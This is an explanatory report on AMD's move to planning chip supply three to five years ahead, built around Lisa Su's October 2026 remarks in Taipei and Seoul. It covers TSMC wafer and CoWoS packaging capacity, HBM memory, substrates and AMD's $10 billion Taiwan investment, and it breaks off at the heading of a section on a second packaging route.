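# AMD's move to planning chip supply three to five years ahead

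## What Lisa Su said, and how AMD gets its chips made

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors. It sells central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in laptops and servers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images in games. It also sells accelerators, which are processors built for AI calculations, under the name Instinct, and is Nvidia's closest rival in that market. AMD split off its chip factories as a separate company in 2009 and is now fabless, meaning that it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. The number of chips it can sell in a given year therefore depends on how much capacity its suppliers have built by then and how much of it they allocate to AMD.

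In October 2026 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the company was now planning three to five years ahead. This planning horizon is how far ahead AMD sets out the supply it expects to need. For an AI accelerator, that supply has three main parts: wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once; advanced packaging, which joins several chips and memory stacks so closely that they work as one processor; and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Planning for this supply is different from buying it, so AMD can expect to need a certain number of wafers in 2030 without having ordered any, and without any customer having ordered the chips.

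### The remarks in Taipei

Su spoke to reporters in Taipei on 6 October. She was there to make sure that AMD's suppliers could raise production of both CPUs and GPUs, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). She had met Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics assembler, and was about to meet Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes AMD's most advanced chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The chairman of the computer maker Asus also came to Su's hotel, according to Chung (2026), in *來台鞏固供應鏈！蘇姿丰：產能上升 但未來需求更多*.

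Su said AMD had raised its supply during 2026 and would "substantially increase" it in 2027. In Taipei, a reporter asked her whether TSMC had discussed with AMD a possible factory investment in Texas, which TSMC was still evaluating. Su did not answer directly, but said there was "very, very high demand for the next several years" and that AMD needed "more advanced wafer capacity". In the same answer, she added that AMD was now planning three to five years ahead.

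The three-to-five-year figure is outside the quotation marks in the Reuters report, so it is the reporter's paraphrase. The word "now" implies that AMD used to plan less far ahead, but Reuters gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Taiwanese coverage of the same day had a different emphasis. The headline of SETN's *記憶體太缺！「她」認證：須提早5年規劃產能* (2026) translates roughly as "Memory is too scarce! She confirms it: capacity must be planned five years early". It gives only the top of the three-to-five-year range, which overstates what Reuters reported, and it applies the horizon to memory, while Reuters applies it to wafers. Su may well have talked about both, since Reuters also reported her saying that AMD was working closely with memory makers to secure enough supply. The accounts agree on the shortage. SETN reported Su saying that demand for AI computing already exceeded what AMD could supply,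 and Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026) gives the same reason for AMD's plan to invest more in its Taiwanese suppliers, where it had already pledged $10 billion in the spring.

### The remarks in Seoul

The next day Su was in Seoul, where she discussed memory. South Korea is home to Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two companies that supply the HBM in AMD's current accelerators. MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026) quotes Su as saying, "Memory is overall supply-constrained". According to JRJ's *AMD苏姿丰在首尔称三星SK海力士至关重要 拟投资数百亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the visit, AMD was pressing memory suppliers to expand as fast as they could and working with customers to get by with less memory per system.

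The fullest version of what Su said about planning is in Korean. Kwon (2026), in *리사 수 AMD CEO "한국 게이머는 세계 최고…삼성·SK와 3~5년 내다본다"*, quoted Su's answer to a question after an event for computer gamers, for the news site iNews24. In English translation, Su said it is important to plan together with partners, "not simply one, two or three years" but out to the next three to five. A second iNews24 story that evening, Kwon and Hwang (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의[종합]*, has a slightly shorter version with the same contrast. Su was presumably speaking English, so any English version of these quotes is a translation of a translation and may not match Su's exact words.

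Even so, the Seoul version differs from the Taipei one in ways that translation doesn't explain. In the Seoul version, Su gives an earlier range of one to three years, which is missing from the Reuters report. She also says it is important for AMD and its suppliers to plan together, whereas in Taipei she described AMD's own planning, which was already under way. Together, the two remarks make a reasonable case that AMD used to plan one to three years ahead and now plans three to five. The case is not conclusive, because Su did not say in Seoul that one to three years had been AMD's own practice. The two ranges also meet at three years, so the change could be modest for some parts and large for others.

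Some Korean headlines went further. Both Lee (2026), in *7개월 만에 온 리사 수, 韓 메모리에 '합격점'…"3~5년 이상 중장기 협력"*, and the Herald Business US edition's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026) have Su calling for cooperation over "three to five years or more". The quotations in iNews24 do not support reading this as a wish for supply agreements of more than five years, because they don't mention an agreement and the range stops at five. The "or more" most likely comes from another remark Su made in Seoul, which Kwon also reports, that AMD's HBM partnerships would last for several generations of the product and not just one. AMD moved from one generation of HBM to the next between 2025 and 2026, so several generations could plausibly run past five years, though a lasting partnership is a looser commitment than a fixed-term contract.

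### From a design to a working rack

Su met with a foundry, an assembler and two memory makers in two days because making an accelerator requires all three kinds of company. AMD's current accelerator, the Instinct MI455X, is a useful example.

The work starts with AMD's engineers, who decide what the processor should do, divide it into several smaller chips, and lay out the circuits of each. AMD then sends out a set of files that describe the pattern of every layer of every chip.

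TSMC makes the chips from the files. It builds up the circuits on a wafer layer by layer, printing a pattern with light, etching it and depositing new material. Each finished wafer carries many copies of a chip, some of them faulty. The industry measures foundry capacity in wafers per month because the number of usable chips on a wafer depends on how large each chip is and what share of them work. AMD has talked to Samsung, which also runs a foundry business, about making some of its chips there. Su said on 7 October that AMD was still looking at such opportunities, and Kwon and Hwang note that nothing had been settled.

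The memory is made in other factories, on a separate schedule. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips, thin them, stack them and run connections vertically through the stack. A stack takes up little room beside the processor and can pass data across many connections at once. AMD developed the first generation of this memory with SK Hynix and in 2015 put it into a graphics card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, which was the first commercial product to use it. Samsung has supplied AMD with HBM3E, the previous generation, since 2025, according to Yonhap's *AMD CEO to visit S. Korea this week for partnerships* (2026). The MI455X uses the newer HBM4, and Su said in Seoul that both Korean companies were supporting AMD well on it.

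Packaging joins the processor chips and memory stacks. In CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, the parts sit side by side on a thin layer that carries very fine wiring between them. This assembly sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the system. TSMC has both made and packaged the chips for AMD's Instinct line. Packaging is hard to plan because all the parts have to be available at once. Even if AMD has enough processor chips and packaging slots, a shortage of HBM or any other part limits how many accelerators it can sell. Planning for more wafers therefore helps little unless AMD also plans for more packaging and memory.

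The last stage is the rack, a cabinet of computing equipment about the size of a large wardrobe. AMD used to sell mostly chips, which server makers built into their own machines. With the MI455X it also offers a complete rack design, Helios, which holds 72 accelerators together with AMD's EPYC server CPUs, networking and cooling. The CPUs use DDR5, a more ordinary kind of memory. A joint announcement of 18 March 2026 covers Samsung's HBM4 for the accelerators and DDR5 for the EPYC processors and Helios (AMD, 2026). AMD does not assemble the racks in volume itself. In 2025 it bought a server builder, ZT Systems, kept the design engineers and sold the factories to the American manufacturer Sanmina, which became its preferred partner for bringing new racks into production. Su presumably met Foxconn because it assembles servers on a very large scale, although Reuters does not say what the two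 discussed. Su said AMD had begun shipping both the MI455X and Helios by 7 October.

### Orders in gigawatts

The customers for these racks are mostly cloud companies and AI developers. The largest have begun to place gigawatt orders, which measure AI hardware by the electric power it will draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with AMD, for example, covers six gigawatts over several generations of accelerator. The unit suits buyers because a data centre's power supply is often the hardest thing to expand, and they want to use all the power they have.

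The gigawatt is a less convenient unit for AMD, which has to convert it into a number of chips before ordering from TSMC. Suppose a Helios rack, with its share of cooling and other overheads, draws 200 kilowatts (an illustrative round number, not AMD's specification). One gigawatt then powers 5,000 racks, which hold 360,000 accelerators at 72 per rack. If the rack draws 250 kilowatts instead, the same gigawatt powers 4,000 racks and 288,000 accelerators, a fifth fewer. Each accelerator requires a certain area of wafer, one packaging job and several stacks of HBM.

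A gigawatt order that runs over several years doesn't fix the number of chips. Later generations may draw more power per chip, so AMD would need fewer of them per gigawatt, though each may well need more memory and a larger package. AMD can calculate the parts it needs fairly exactly for the generation now shipping, but for hardware it will deliver in 2030, it has to estimate the design before it can estimate the parts.

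### Four things that "planning ahead" can mean

A company that says it is planning its supply years ahead could mean any of several arrangements, which differ mainly in how much it would cost to back out.

The weakest form of planning is an internal forecast of how many wafers, packages and HBM stacks AMD will need in each coming year. AMD's planners can revise it whenever they like without telling suppliers.

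AMD can also share the forecast with its suppliers, who use it when deciding what to build. Sharing forecasts is ordinary in the business, and large sums depend on it. At TSMC's shareholder meeting in June 2026, its chairman, C. C. Wei, was asked how long the company's heavy spending on new capacity would last. TechNews' *台積電股東會》魏哲家：不確定何時是投資高原期，對公司未來成長深具信心* (2026) reports that Wei based his confidence in the next few years on forecasts from TSMC's customers and from its customers' customers. A shared forecast does not by itself oblige AMD to buy anything, but a foundry that builds because of one and then doesn't receive the orders will trust the next one less.

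With a reservation, the supplier sets capacity aside for one buyer. The buyer often makes a prepayment to hold the capacity or help build it. Terms vary widely, and a buyer that cancels may lose its deposit or only its place in the queue.

A binding contract goes further and requires the buyer to pay for future supply, an obligation accountants call a purchase commitment. If demand falls short, the buyer still owes the money unless it can negotiate a release.

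In March, AMD and Samsung announced a memorandum of understanding, which falls between a forecast and a purchase commitment. Such a document records what two companies intend to do and usually obliges neither of them to trade. It is firmer than a forecast because both companies have publicly put their names to it.

Su said in Taipei that AMD looks three to five years ahead when it works out what it will need, which establishes that it has an internal forecast. In Seoul she spoke of planning together with partners, which points to a shared forecast as well, though she described this as important to do, not as already done for every part. Her direct quotes from the two cities don't establish that AMD has reserved supply or signed a contract. Kwon's paraphrase comes closer. In it, Su explains that AMD must secure volumes of HBM, CPUs and packaging several years in advance, and "secure" suggests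 more than forecasting. But the paraphrase describes a need and gives no quantity, price or supplier.

Evidence of actual contracts came four weeks later, when AMD said on its 3 November earnings call that it had long-term agreements, meaning supply contracts that cover several years, with some of its memory suppliers (Park, 2026, *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정*). AMD did not name the suppliers. Park takes Samsung to be the largest of them, a reasonable guess based on meetings between the two companies' leaders in the spring. Park does not give the length of the agreements, so they could cover all of the three to five years Su spoke of or only the early part.

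## Wafers: why foundry capacity is arranged years in advance

TSMC takes years to add wafer capacity. C. C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said in April 2026 that building a new factory takes two to three years, and raising its output to the planned level takes another one to two (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The total is three to five years, the same range as Su's planning horizon.

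### From an empty site to a finished wafer

A factory starts with land, permits, water and enough electricity to run day and night. When an analyst asked in January about power for data centres, Wei said his first worry was having enough in Taiwan for TSMC's own expansion (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC also buys land early. In January, when it was building its third Arizona factory and applying for permits for a fourth, it had already bought a second large plot nearby. Wei's figure of two to three years covers construction, so land, permits and power may well add to it.

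Builders then put up the shell and fit out the clean room, where the air is heavily filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC had begun building its second Japanese factory by January 2026 and expects volume production there in 2028, which fits Wei's estimate.

TSMC has to order machines while the building is still going up. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer, are among the hardest to get. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and delivery generally takes more than a year. ASML has to plan ahead too. An analyst on TSMC's July results call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC said on that call that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. By October it was describing equipment supply as tight, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn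 with a partial transcript of the October call.

A chip factory starts production long after its building is finished. TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026. It is installing machines there during 2026 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half after the building was ready.

Engineers use part of that time to qualify the production line. They run test wafers, measure the results and adjust the machines until the chips meet the specification, and customers then test the chips themselves. Many chips fail at first. The yield, which is the share of chips that work, rises as engineers trace the faults, and TSMC installs more machines during the same period. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025. It accounted for 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of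 2026 and 8% in the third. Those shares somewhat understate the growth, because TSMC's total revenue was also rising, but they show how long a new process takes to become a large part of supply.

A leading-edge wafer, meaning one made with the newest processes, then usually spends three to four months in production, because it goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same kinds of machine many times. As a crude check, TSMC reported inventory equal to 87 days in July, and much of a foundry's inventory is unfinished wafers. Packaging and testing come after production.

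On these figures, TSMC can ship the first wafers from a new factory a little over two to three years after construction starts, and it reaches full output after three to five. Some of its announced timelines look shorter. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reported that in October TSMC said it would add another 3-nanometre factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. TSMC already has a large cluster of factories there, so it probably had land and power ready and may have begun some of the work before the announcement.

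### Why one or two years was too short

Su said in Taipei that AMD used to plan about one to two years ahead, a remark that Reuters left out but Wu (2026) quoted in *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰：台灣對半導體供應鏈至關重要*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency. She said AMD was now discussing closer joint planning with its partners for the next three, four or five years, so that all the capacity would be ready at the same time. This is better evidence of a change than the Seoul remarks, because here Su was describing AMD's own past practice.

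Suppose TSMC had started building a factory on 6 October 2026, the day Su spoke. By Wei's figures, the factory would start production between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. A two-year plan would end in October 2028, before TSMC had sold any wafers from it. AMD could still compete for wafers from factories that TSMC had already built or begun, but its forecast would come too late to affect how many factories there were. A plan that looked three to five years ahead, to between late 2029 and late 2031, would cover the years in which the new factory was increasing its output.

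TSMC's spending follows the same timetable. Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and was meant for 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC gets more wafers mainly by running its existing factories more productively. It is also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and shifting production between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. These measures can help within a year or two, but they can increase output from existing machines only so far.

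The full cycle for a new process is longer still. TSMC's next major process, A14, is due in volume production in 2028. Wei said in July that developing such a technology, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Customers don't have to commit at the start of that cycle, but they do have to begin working with TSMC at least two to three years before production, because their engineers must learn what the process can do before they can design a chip for it. AMD therefore has to start its designs at about the same time as TSMC starts building the capacity.

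### What a customer can still change

Before construction, customers can influence almost everything about a factory, including where TSMC builds it and which process it will run. The choice of process can stay open after construction begins. In January TSMC was already building its second Japanese factory but said the technology would depend on customers' needs, and in April it chose 3-nanometre production. Once TSMC has ordered machines for a particular process, switching to another is slow and costly, although the conversion of 5-nanometre machines shows that it is possible between neighbouring generations.

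When the factory is running, a customer can usually still change which of its products the wafers are for. If AMD has designed both a CPU and an accelerator chip for the same process, it can ask for more of one and fewer of the other, but it can't move the wafers to a process for which it has no finished design. The choice of chip is fixed once TSMC starts a wafer. After that, AMD could at most have some wafers held partway and correct a fault in the upper layers of wiring, which TSMC adds last. AMD's contract determines whether it can take fewer wafers and what that would cost.

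### How short capacity was in 2026

TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 twice during the year, and Wei described supply as short throughout.

| Results call | Planned capital spending for 2026 | What TSMC said about supply |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, January | $52–56 billion | Capacity very tight; it hopes to narrow the gap in 2028–29 |
| TSMC, April | Towards $56 billion | Supply to remain very tight, with three more 3-nanometre factories planned |
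| TSMC, July | $60–64 billion | The gap is "very big" |
| Zhang, October | $60–64 billion | Expanding at an unprecedented pace, with nearly 20 factories under construction |

The July range is about 50% more than the $40.9 billion TSMC spent in 2025, and more than twice the $29.8 billion it spent in 2024. Wafer output will grow less than spending. Wei said in July that demand was the main reason for the higher budget, and that rising machine prices were the second. In January TSMC had also said that a given monthly capacity costs substantially more to build for 2-nanometre wafers than for 3-nanometre ones. The clearest figure for output came in October, when TSMC said it expected annual capacity for its 2-nanometre family to more than double in 2027. That growth starts from a low base, because the process is still in its first year or so of production.

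On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst told Wei that analysts were assuming demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was really much larger. On that assumption, TSMC could fill between two-thirds and about three-quarters of the demand. Wei declined to give a figure and repeated that the gap was very big. The 30% to 50% range is therefore only the analysts' guess, though Wei did not suggest it was too high.

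The shortage also spread beyond TSMC. In January, Wei said cloud companies had told him that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips, not power. By the shareholders' meeting in June, he was naming both power and chip capacity as bottlenecks, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026). He said AI had developed faster than anyone expected and the whole supply chain had failed to keep up. TechNews' *AI 時代從設備到記憶體皆面臨產能挑戰，魏哲家：台積電努力不當瓶頸* (2026) reports that he saw strains from equipment to memory and that TSMC was trying not to be the bottleneck.

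TSMC makes only part of its building plans public. In 2021 it published a three-year spending plan of $100 billion. When analysts asked for a similar figure in January, April and July 2026, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said each time only that spending over the next three years would be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three. In July TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, but Wei said there was no firm schedule and the pace would depend on the market. AMD presumably learns more in private, and one practical reason to plan jointly is to discuss factories that don't yet have a public date.

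### How TSMC decides how much to build

TSMC adds up its customers' forecasts for each product and separately estimates the size of the whole market. Wei explained in July why adding up forecasts isn't enough. He believes each customer's forecast is honest, but said, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." For example, if three chip designers each expect to win half of the same market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it. At most two of them can be right, and a foundry that built enough capacity for all three would have idle machines.

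So TSMC also questions its customers' customers, who are mostly large cloud companies. Wei said in January that he had spent three or four months talking to them to find out whether the demand was real. He asked for evidence that AI was helping their businesses and checked whether they could afford what they planned to buy. TSMC also looked at the supply of power turbines, racks and cooling systems, since a shortage of any of these could leave its chips sitting in a warehouse. By July it was tracking individual data centres' progress, and in October it said it had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. Wei said the results were good.

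These checks are most useful for chips that TSMC will deliver soon. A half-built data centre is good evidence that its owner will need processors in 2027, but weak evidence of what the owner will want in 2030, when a factory TSMC starts now might reach full output. For the later years TSMC must rely much more on forecasts and on Wei's judgement. In January Wei told an analyst he did not know whether the industry would have three, four or five good years in a row, though he thought demand for AI looked almost endless. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was unsure whether it would dip before then.

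TSMC has good reason to invest carefully, because its profits depend on keeping its factories busy in weak years as well as strong ones. Wei said in January that getting this year's investment wrong would be "a big disaster" for the company. In July, however, a JPMorgan analyst argued that a market leader shouldn't want a shortage to last very long, and Wei agreed that TSMC takes competition into account.

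An AMD forecast reaching to 2030 can affect TSMC's decisions, but TSMC probably won't add enough capacity to match it in full. TSMC is likely to discount the forecast, along with those of other customers, and compare it with what cloud companies say. Some of those companies already ask TSMC directly for capacity. AMD's forecast will be more persuasive if they confirm that they intend to buy AMD's processors rather than a rival's.

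### AMD's place among the customers

AMD needs TSMC's newest process for both its server CPUs and its accelerators. In May 2026 it announced that Venice, its next server CPU, had entered production in Taiwan on the 2-nanometre process, with production in Arizona to follow, according to TrendForce's *AMD's Lisa Su Reportedly to Visit TSMC for 2nm Capacity* (2026). AMD described Venice as the first high-performance computing chip to enter production on that process. Verano, a later server CPU, will also use it. The MI455X accelerator combines 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips, so a shortage of either kind of wafer would limit its production.

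AMD's products therefore compete with each other for wafers. According to TrendForce, which cites Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, Su said that data centres used to have about one CPU for every four GPUs, and that AI agents could push the ratio closer to one to one. If that happens, AMD will need many more CPU wafers while it is also trying to ship more accelerators. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply among the different kinds of AI chip, which all use similar leading-edge processes.

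Competition for wafers from other companies is larger. Smartphone makers want 2-nanometre wafers, and TSMC's 3-nanometre lines also serve carmakers and produce base dies, the bottom layer of some HBM stacks. Several cloud companies now design their own accelerators, which compete with AMD's for wafers and customers. DIGITIMES's *台積3/2奈米、CoWoS仍吃緊 AWS、聯發科、TPU產能配置有變* (2026) reported in September that 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all still short, and that TSMC was changing the allocations for Amazon's cloud business, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek and Google's TPU AI processor as large customers' orders changed.

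TSMC said in April that it doesn't play favourites among customers, but it has not said publicly how it divides wafers when demand exceeds supply. In May the *Commercial Times* reported that Su might meet Wei in person to secure 2-nanometre and packaging capacity, and Su visited TSMC again in October. The visits suggest that AMD doesn't regard its share as settled, although a chief executive would probably visit such an important supplier anyway.

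Some technology companies have responded to the shortage by considering building their own factories. Speaking in Taipei, Su rejected that option for AMD. She said the company would keep its "asset-light" model but plan further ahead with its suppliers, Wu reports. Planning three to five years ahead is thus partly a substitute for owning a factory. AMD avoids the cost of building one but gives up control over when one is built.

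### The possible plant in Texas

The question to Su about Texas on 6 October made sense because AMD has had large operations in the state for decades. Su answered indirectly, and Wu reports the answer more fully than Reuters does. Su thanked TSMC for its efforts to expand, praised the performance of its Arizona factory and hoped the company would open more capacity around the world. Su did not say whether AMD had discussed a Texas plant with TSMC or wanted wafers from one.

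Nine days later, on TSMC's October results call, Wei confirmed that the company was looking at sites in the United States outside Arizona, including Texas, and had sent a team there for a full assessment. TSMC was also considering working with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project in Texas, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei said that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate any factory involved.

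TSMC had made no decision at that point. If it approved a new plant in early 2027 and started work at once, production would begin in 2029 or 2030 and reach full output between 2030 and 2032, based on Wei's usual figures. A Texas plant would come too late for the shortage AMD faces in 2027, but would just about fall within a three- to five-year plan. Using a factory that Terafab had already begun could be quicker.

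### Samsung as a second foundry

AMD could also buy wafers from Samsung, and AMD's need for memory gives Samsung a reason to propose it. *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reported on 8 October that Samsung hoped to turn its memory business with AMD into foundry orders. Su had spoken of talks about a "broader partnership", but nothing had been settled when she left Seoul.

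Even after a firm decision to use Samsung, AMD would wait years for chips, because it can't send Samsung the files it made for TSMC. Each foundry's process has its own design rules, such as how close together two wires can run, and its transistors behave differently. AMD's engineers would have to rebuild much of the detailed layout from Samsung's standard circuit blocks and check that the chip still met its speed and power targets. Many chips also contain ready-made parts, such as memory interfaces, which would need versions for Samsung's process. Samsung would then make test chips and a new set of masks, the patterned plates used to print a wafer, and its yield on the design would start low.

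TSMC has designed A13, a variant of its A14 process, to work with A14's design rules, and presents this as an advantage for customers moving their designs. If moving between two closely related processes at one foundry takes this much preparation, moving to another foundry will take a good deal more.

Wei said in July that switching foundries takes about five years, from learning the technology to high-volume production. He has an interest in making a switch sound slow. His January figures add up to three to five years, with two to three to master a technology and design for it and another one to two to ramp up production. AMD could move faster if it had already tested Samsung's process or started with a simpler chip. Designing a new product for Samsung from the start would also avoid doing the layout twice, though the engineers would still have to learn the process. On the January figures,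 a product that AMD began designing for Samsung in early 2027 would reach high volume between 2030 and 2032.

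## Advanced packaging: why AMD is paying to expand it

AMD can't sell the chips on a finished wafer until another company packages them. TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which most AI chips use, has been in short supply since 2023, according to SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026), which draws on TrendForce's research.

### How CoWoS joins the chips

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. The key part is the interposer, the thin wiring layer under the processor chips and HBM stacks.

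TSMC tests the chips on each processor wafer, saws the wafer apart and keeps the chips that pass. For some products it also stacks chips directly on top of each other, a method it calls SoIC. It makes the interposers many at a time on separate wafers. In the original version, CoWoS-S, each interposer is a single piece of silicon with vertical connections through it. A newer version, CoWoS-L, uses small silicon bridges only where two chips need dense wiring between them, and sets the bridges in a cheaper moulded layer. AMD uses both CoWoS-L and a form of SoIC in its AI and data centre products.

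Machines then place the processor chips and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, lining up thousands of tiny solder bumps under each part. Resin fills the gaps and holds everything in place. TSMC thins the back of the wafer to reach the vertical connections, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer into modules. Each module goes onto a substrate and gets a lid that carries away heat, and then the package is tested.

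Mistakes are expensive at this stage because one bad joint can ruin a package full of good parts. If a package has 20 parts and each is attached successfully 99.5% of the time (illustrative numbers), only about 90% of packages will work (0.995^20 ≈ 0.90). At 99.9% per part, about 98% will work. A new packaging line, like a new wafer line, therefore needs a period of adjustment before its output is worth much.

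Testing can also hold up production. C. C. Wei said on TSMC's July call that testers were in short supply because some customers' products now needed more of them, so TSMC was spending more on testers.

The packages are also getting bigger. The industry measures them against the reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is about 858 square millimetres. In October Wei said TSMC was mass-producing packages five times that size and developing versions nine and 14 times that size, Zhang reports. By area alone, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 16 interposers of the five-reticle size, nine of the nine-reticle size or five of the 14-reticle size. The real numbers are lower because rectangular interposers leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. A packaging plant that handles the same number of wafers each month will therefore produce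 fewer accelerators as packages grow, although each should be more powerful.

TSMC plans to replace the round wafer with a square panel, a method it calls CoPoS, for "chip on panel on substrate". According to TrendForce (2026), the panels measure 310 by 310 millimetres. They have about 36% more area than a wafer, and less of it is wasted at the edges.

A good processor chip has to wait in storage until a packaging slot is free. AMD can't ship it and let the customer add memory later, because the processor connects to its HBM through the interposer. AMD has usually already paid for the wafer, and the chip loses value as newer products approach.

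### The substrate underneath

The substrate is a separate product made by separate companies. It spreads the module's very fine connections out to a spacing that an ordinary circuit board can handle, and it delivers power. Manufacturers start with a stiff core of glass cloth and resin, then add layers of insulating film and copper wiring on both sides. A larger package needs a larger substrate, usually with more layers, and a fault in any layer can ruin the whole substrate. As with interposers, a factory gets fewer good substrates from the same equipment as packages grow.

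SemiMedia reports that by May 2026 the shortage had spread from packaging to substrates, packaging equipment and some raw materials. Substrate makers have few suppliers for some of those materials. One Japanese company, Ajinomoto, supplies nearly all of the insulating film. This is presumably why AMD deals with substrate makers directly instead of leaving that to its packaging suppliers.

Glass-core substrates could eventually help, because glass stays flatter than resin at large sizes. TrendForce expects commercial-scale production only after 2030, which is at or beyond the far end of AMD's planning horizon.

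### How short packaging was in 2026

In July, analysts asked Wei about EMIB-T, Intel's rival packaging method, which puts silicon bridges inside the substrate. He said TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He said he welcomed Intel's method because customers who could get chips packaged elsewhere would buy more of TSMC's wafers. Wafers are the larger part of TSMC's business, so his answer suggests that the packaging shortage was reducing its wafer sales.

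Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, reported in late May that TSMC did about 90% of advanced packaging for AI chips and that Nvidia had secured around 60% of TSMC's capacity. Those shares would give Nvidia about 54% of the world's supply and leave 36% at TSMC for AMD and everyone else, including the cloud companies that design their own accelerators. The 90% may be too high. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that 28% of the 2026 capacity for CoWoS and similar methods would be "CoWoS-like", a label that normally means similar packaging from other companies. That would put TSMC's share nearer 72%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one is a share of AI chips and the other a share of wafers, and the forecast was almost a year older. Both outlets describe Nvidia as TSMC's largest packaging customer, so AMD is competing for what remains.

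In May, Su said AMD was satisfied with its current CoWoS supply from TSMC and that memory was becoming another pressure point, DIGITIMES reported. But DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who believed AMD was looking for alternatives because it had limited access to CoWoS.

Both accounts could be right. Su was talking about current supply, and in May AMD had not yet begun shipping the MI455X in volume, so its largest need for packaging was still to come. Other parts may also have been scarcer than packaging at the time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the main constraint on AI hardware had moved from CoWoS to advanced wafers and memory. Su also had a reason to be polite about TSMC, since she was visiting Taiwan to ask it for capacity.

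By October she was asking for more packaging capacity. She said in Taipei that AMD was working with TSMC, packaging and testing companies, and substrate makers to add capacity faster, according to the Central News Agency.

### The $10 billion plan for Taiwan

On 21 May 2026 AMD (2026) announced "more than $10 billion in investments across the Taiwan ecosystem". The partners it named cover most of the route from a loose chip to a finished rack:

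| Part of the work | Partners AMD named |
|---|---|
| Packaging | ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Powertech (PTI) |
| Substrates | Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus |
| Servers and racks | Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron, Inventec and AIC |

ASE is the world's largest independent packaging and testing company. TSMC is not among the partners quoted in the announcement.

The next day, Su said the money would go mainly to advanced packaging, substrates and the manufacture of rack-scale systems, Lee and Blanchard reported for Reuters. She said the lead times were long because the partners "have to secure land and buildings and manufacturing capacity". AMD was "co-investing" with them so that there would be enough capacity for 2026 and beyond, including through 2029.

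Co-investing means AMD puts in money alongside its suppliers' spending. It could make prepayments that the supplier later deducts from its bills, buy machines and install them in the supplier's factory, lend money, take a shareholding or pay for development work. These options differ a good deal in risk. AMD gets a prepayment back as long as it keeps ordering, but it might struggle to resell a machine built for its own packages. AMD has not said which forms it is using, how the money is divided among the partners, when it will pay or whether the partners' own spending counts towards the $10 billion.

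If AMD spent $10 billion evenly from 2026 to 2029, it would spend $2.5 billion a year. TSMC plans to put 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, into packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items. AMD's annual sum would be roughly a fifth to two-fifths of that, though part of AMD's spending is for racks. That is a lot for a company that owns no chip factories, and enough to pay for substantial new packaging capacity.

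AMD probably has to pay because its partners face more risk than TSMC does. If AMD orders fewer CoWoS packages than it forecast, TSMC can offer much of the capacity to Nvidia or a cloud company. A packaging company that equips a line for a method developed with AMD has fewer other buyers, at least at first. Sharing the cost makes the supplier more willing to build early and, depending on the contracts, gives AMD a stronger claim on the output.

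In October Su said that the plan was on schedule and that AMD was "increasing that number", the Central News Agency reported. She gave no new total. MarketWatch said in a headline the next day that AMD's chief executive planned to invest "tens of billions", but the article mentions only the $10 billion for Taiwan. The larger figure may include spending in other countries, so it is poor evidence for the new size of the Taiwan plan.

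### Elevated fanout bridge, the second route

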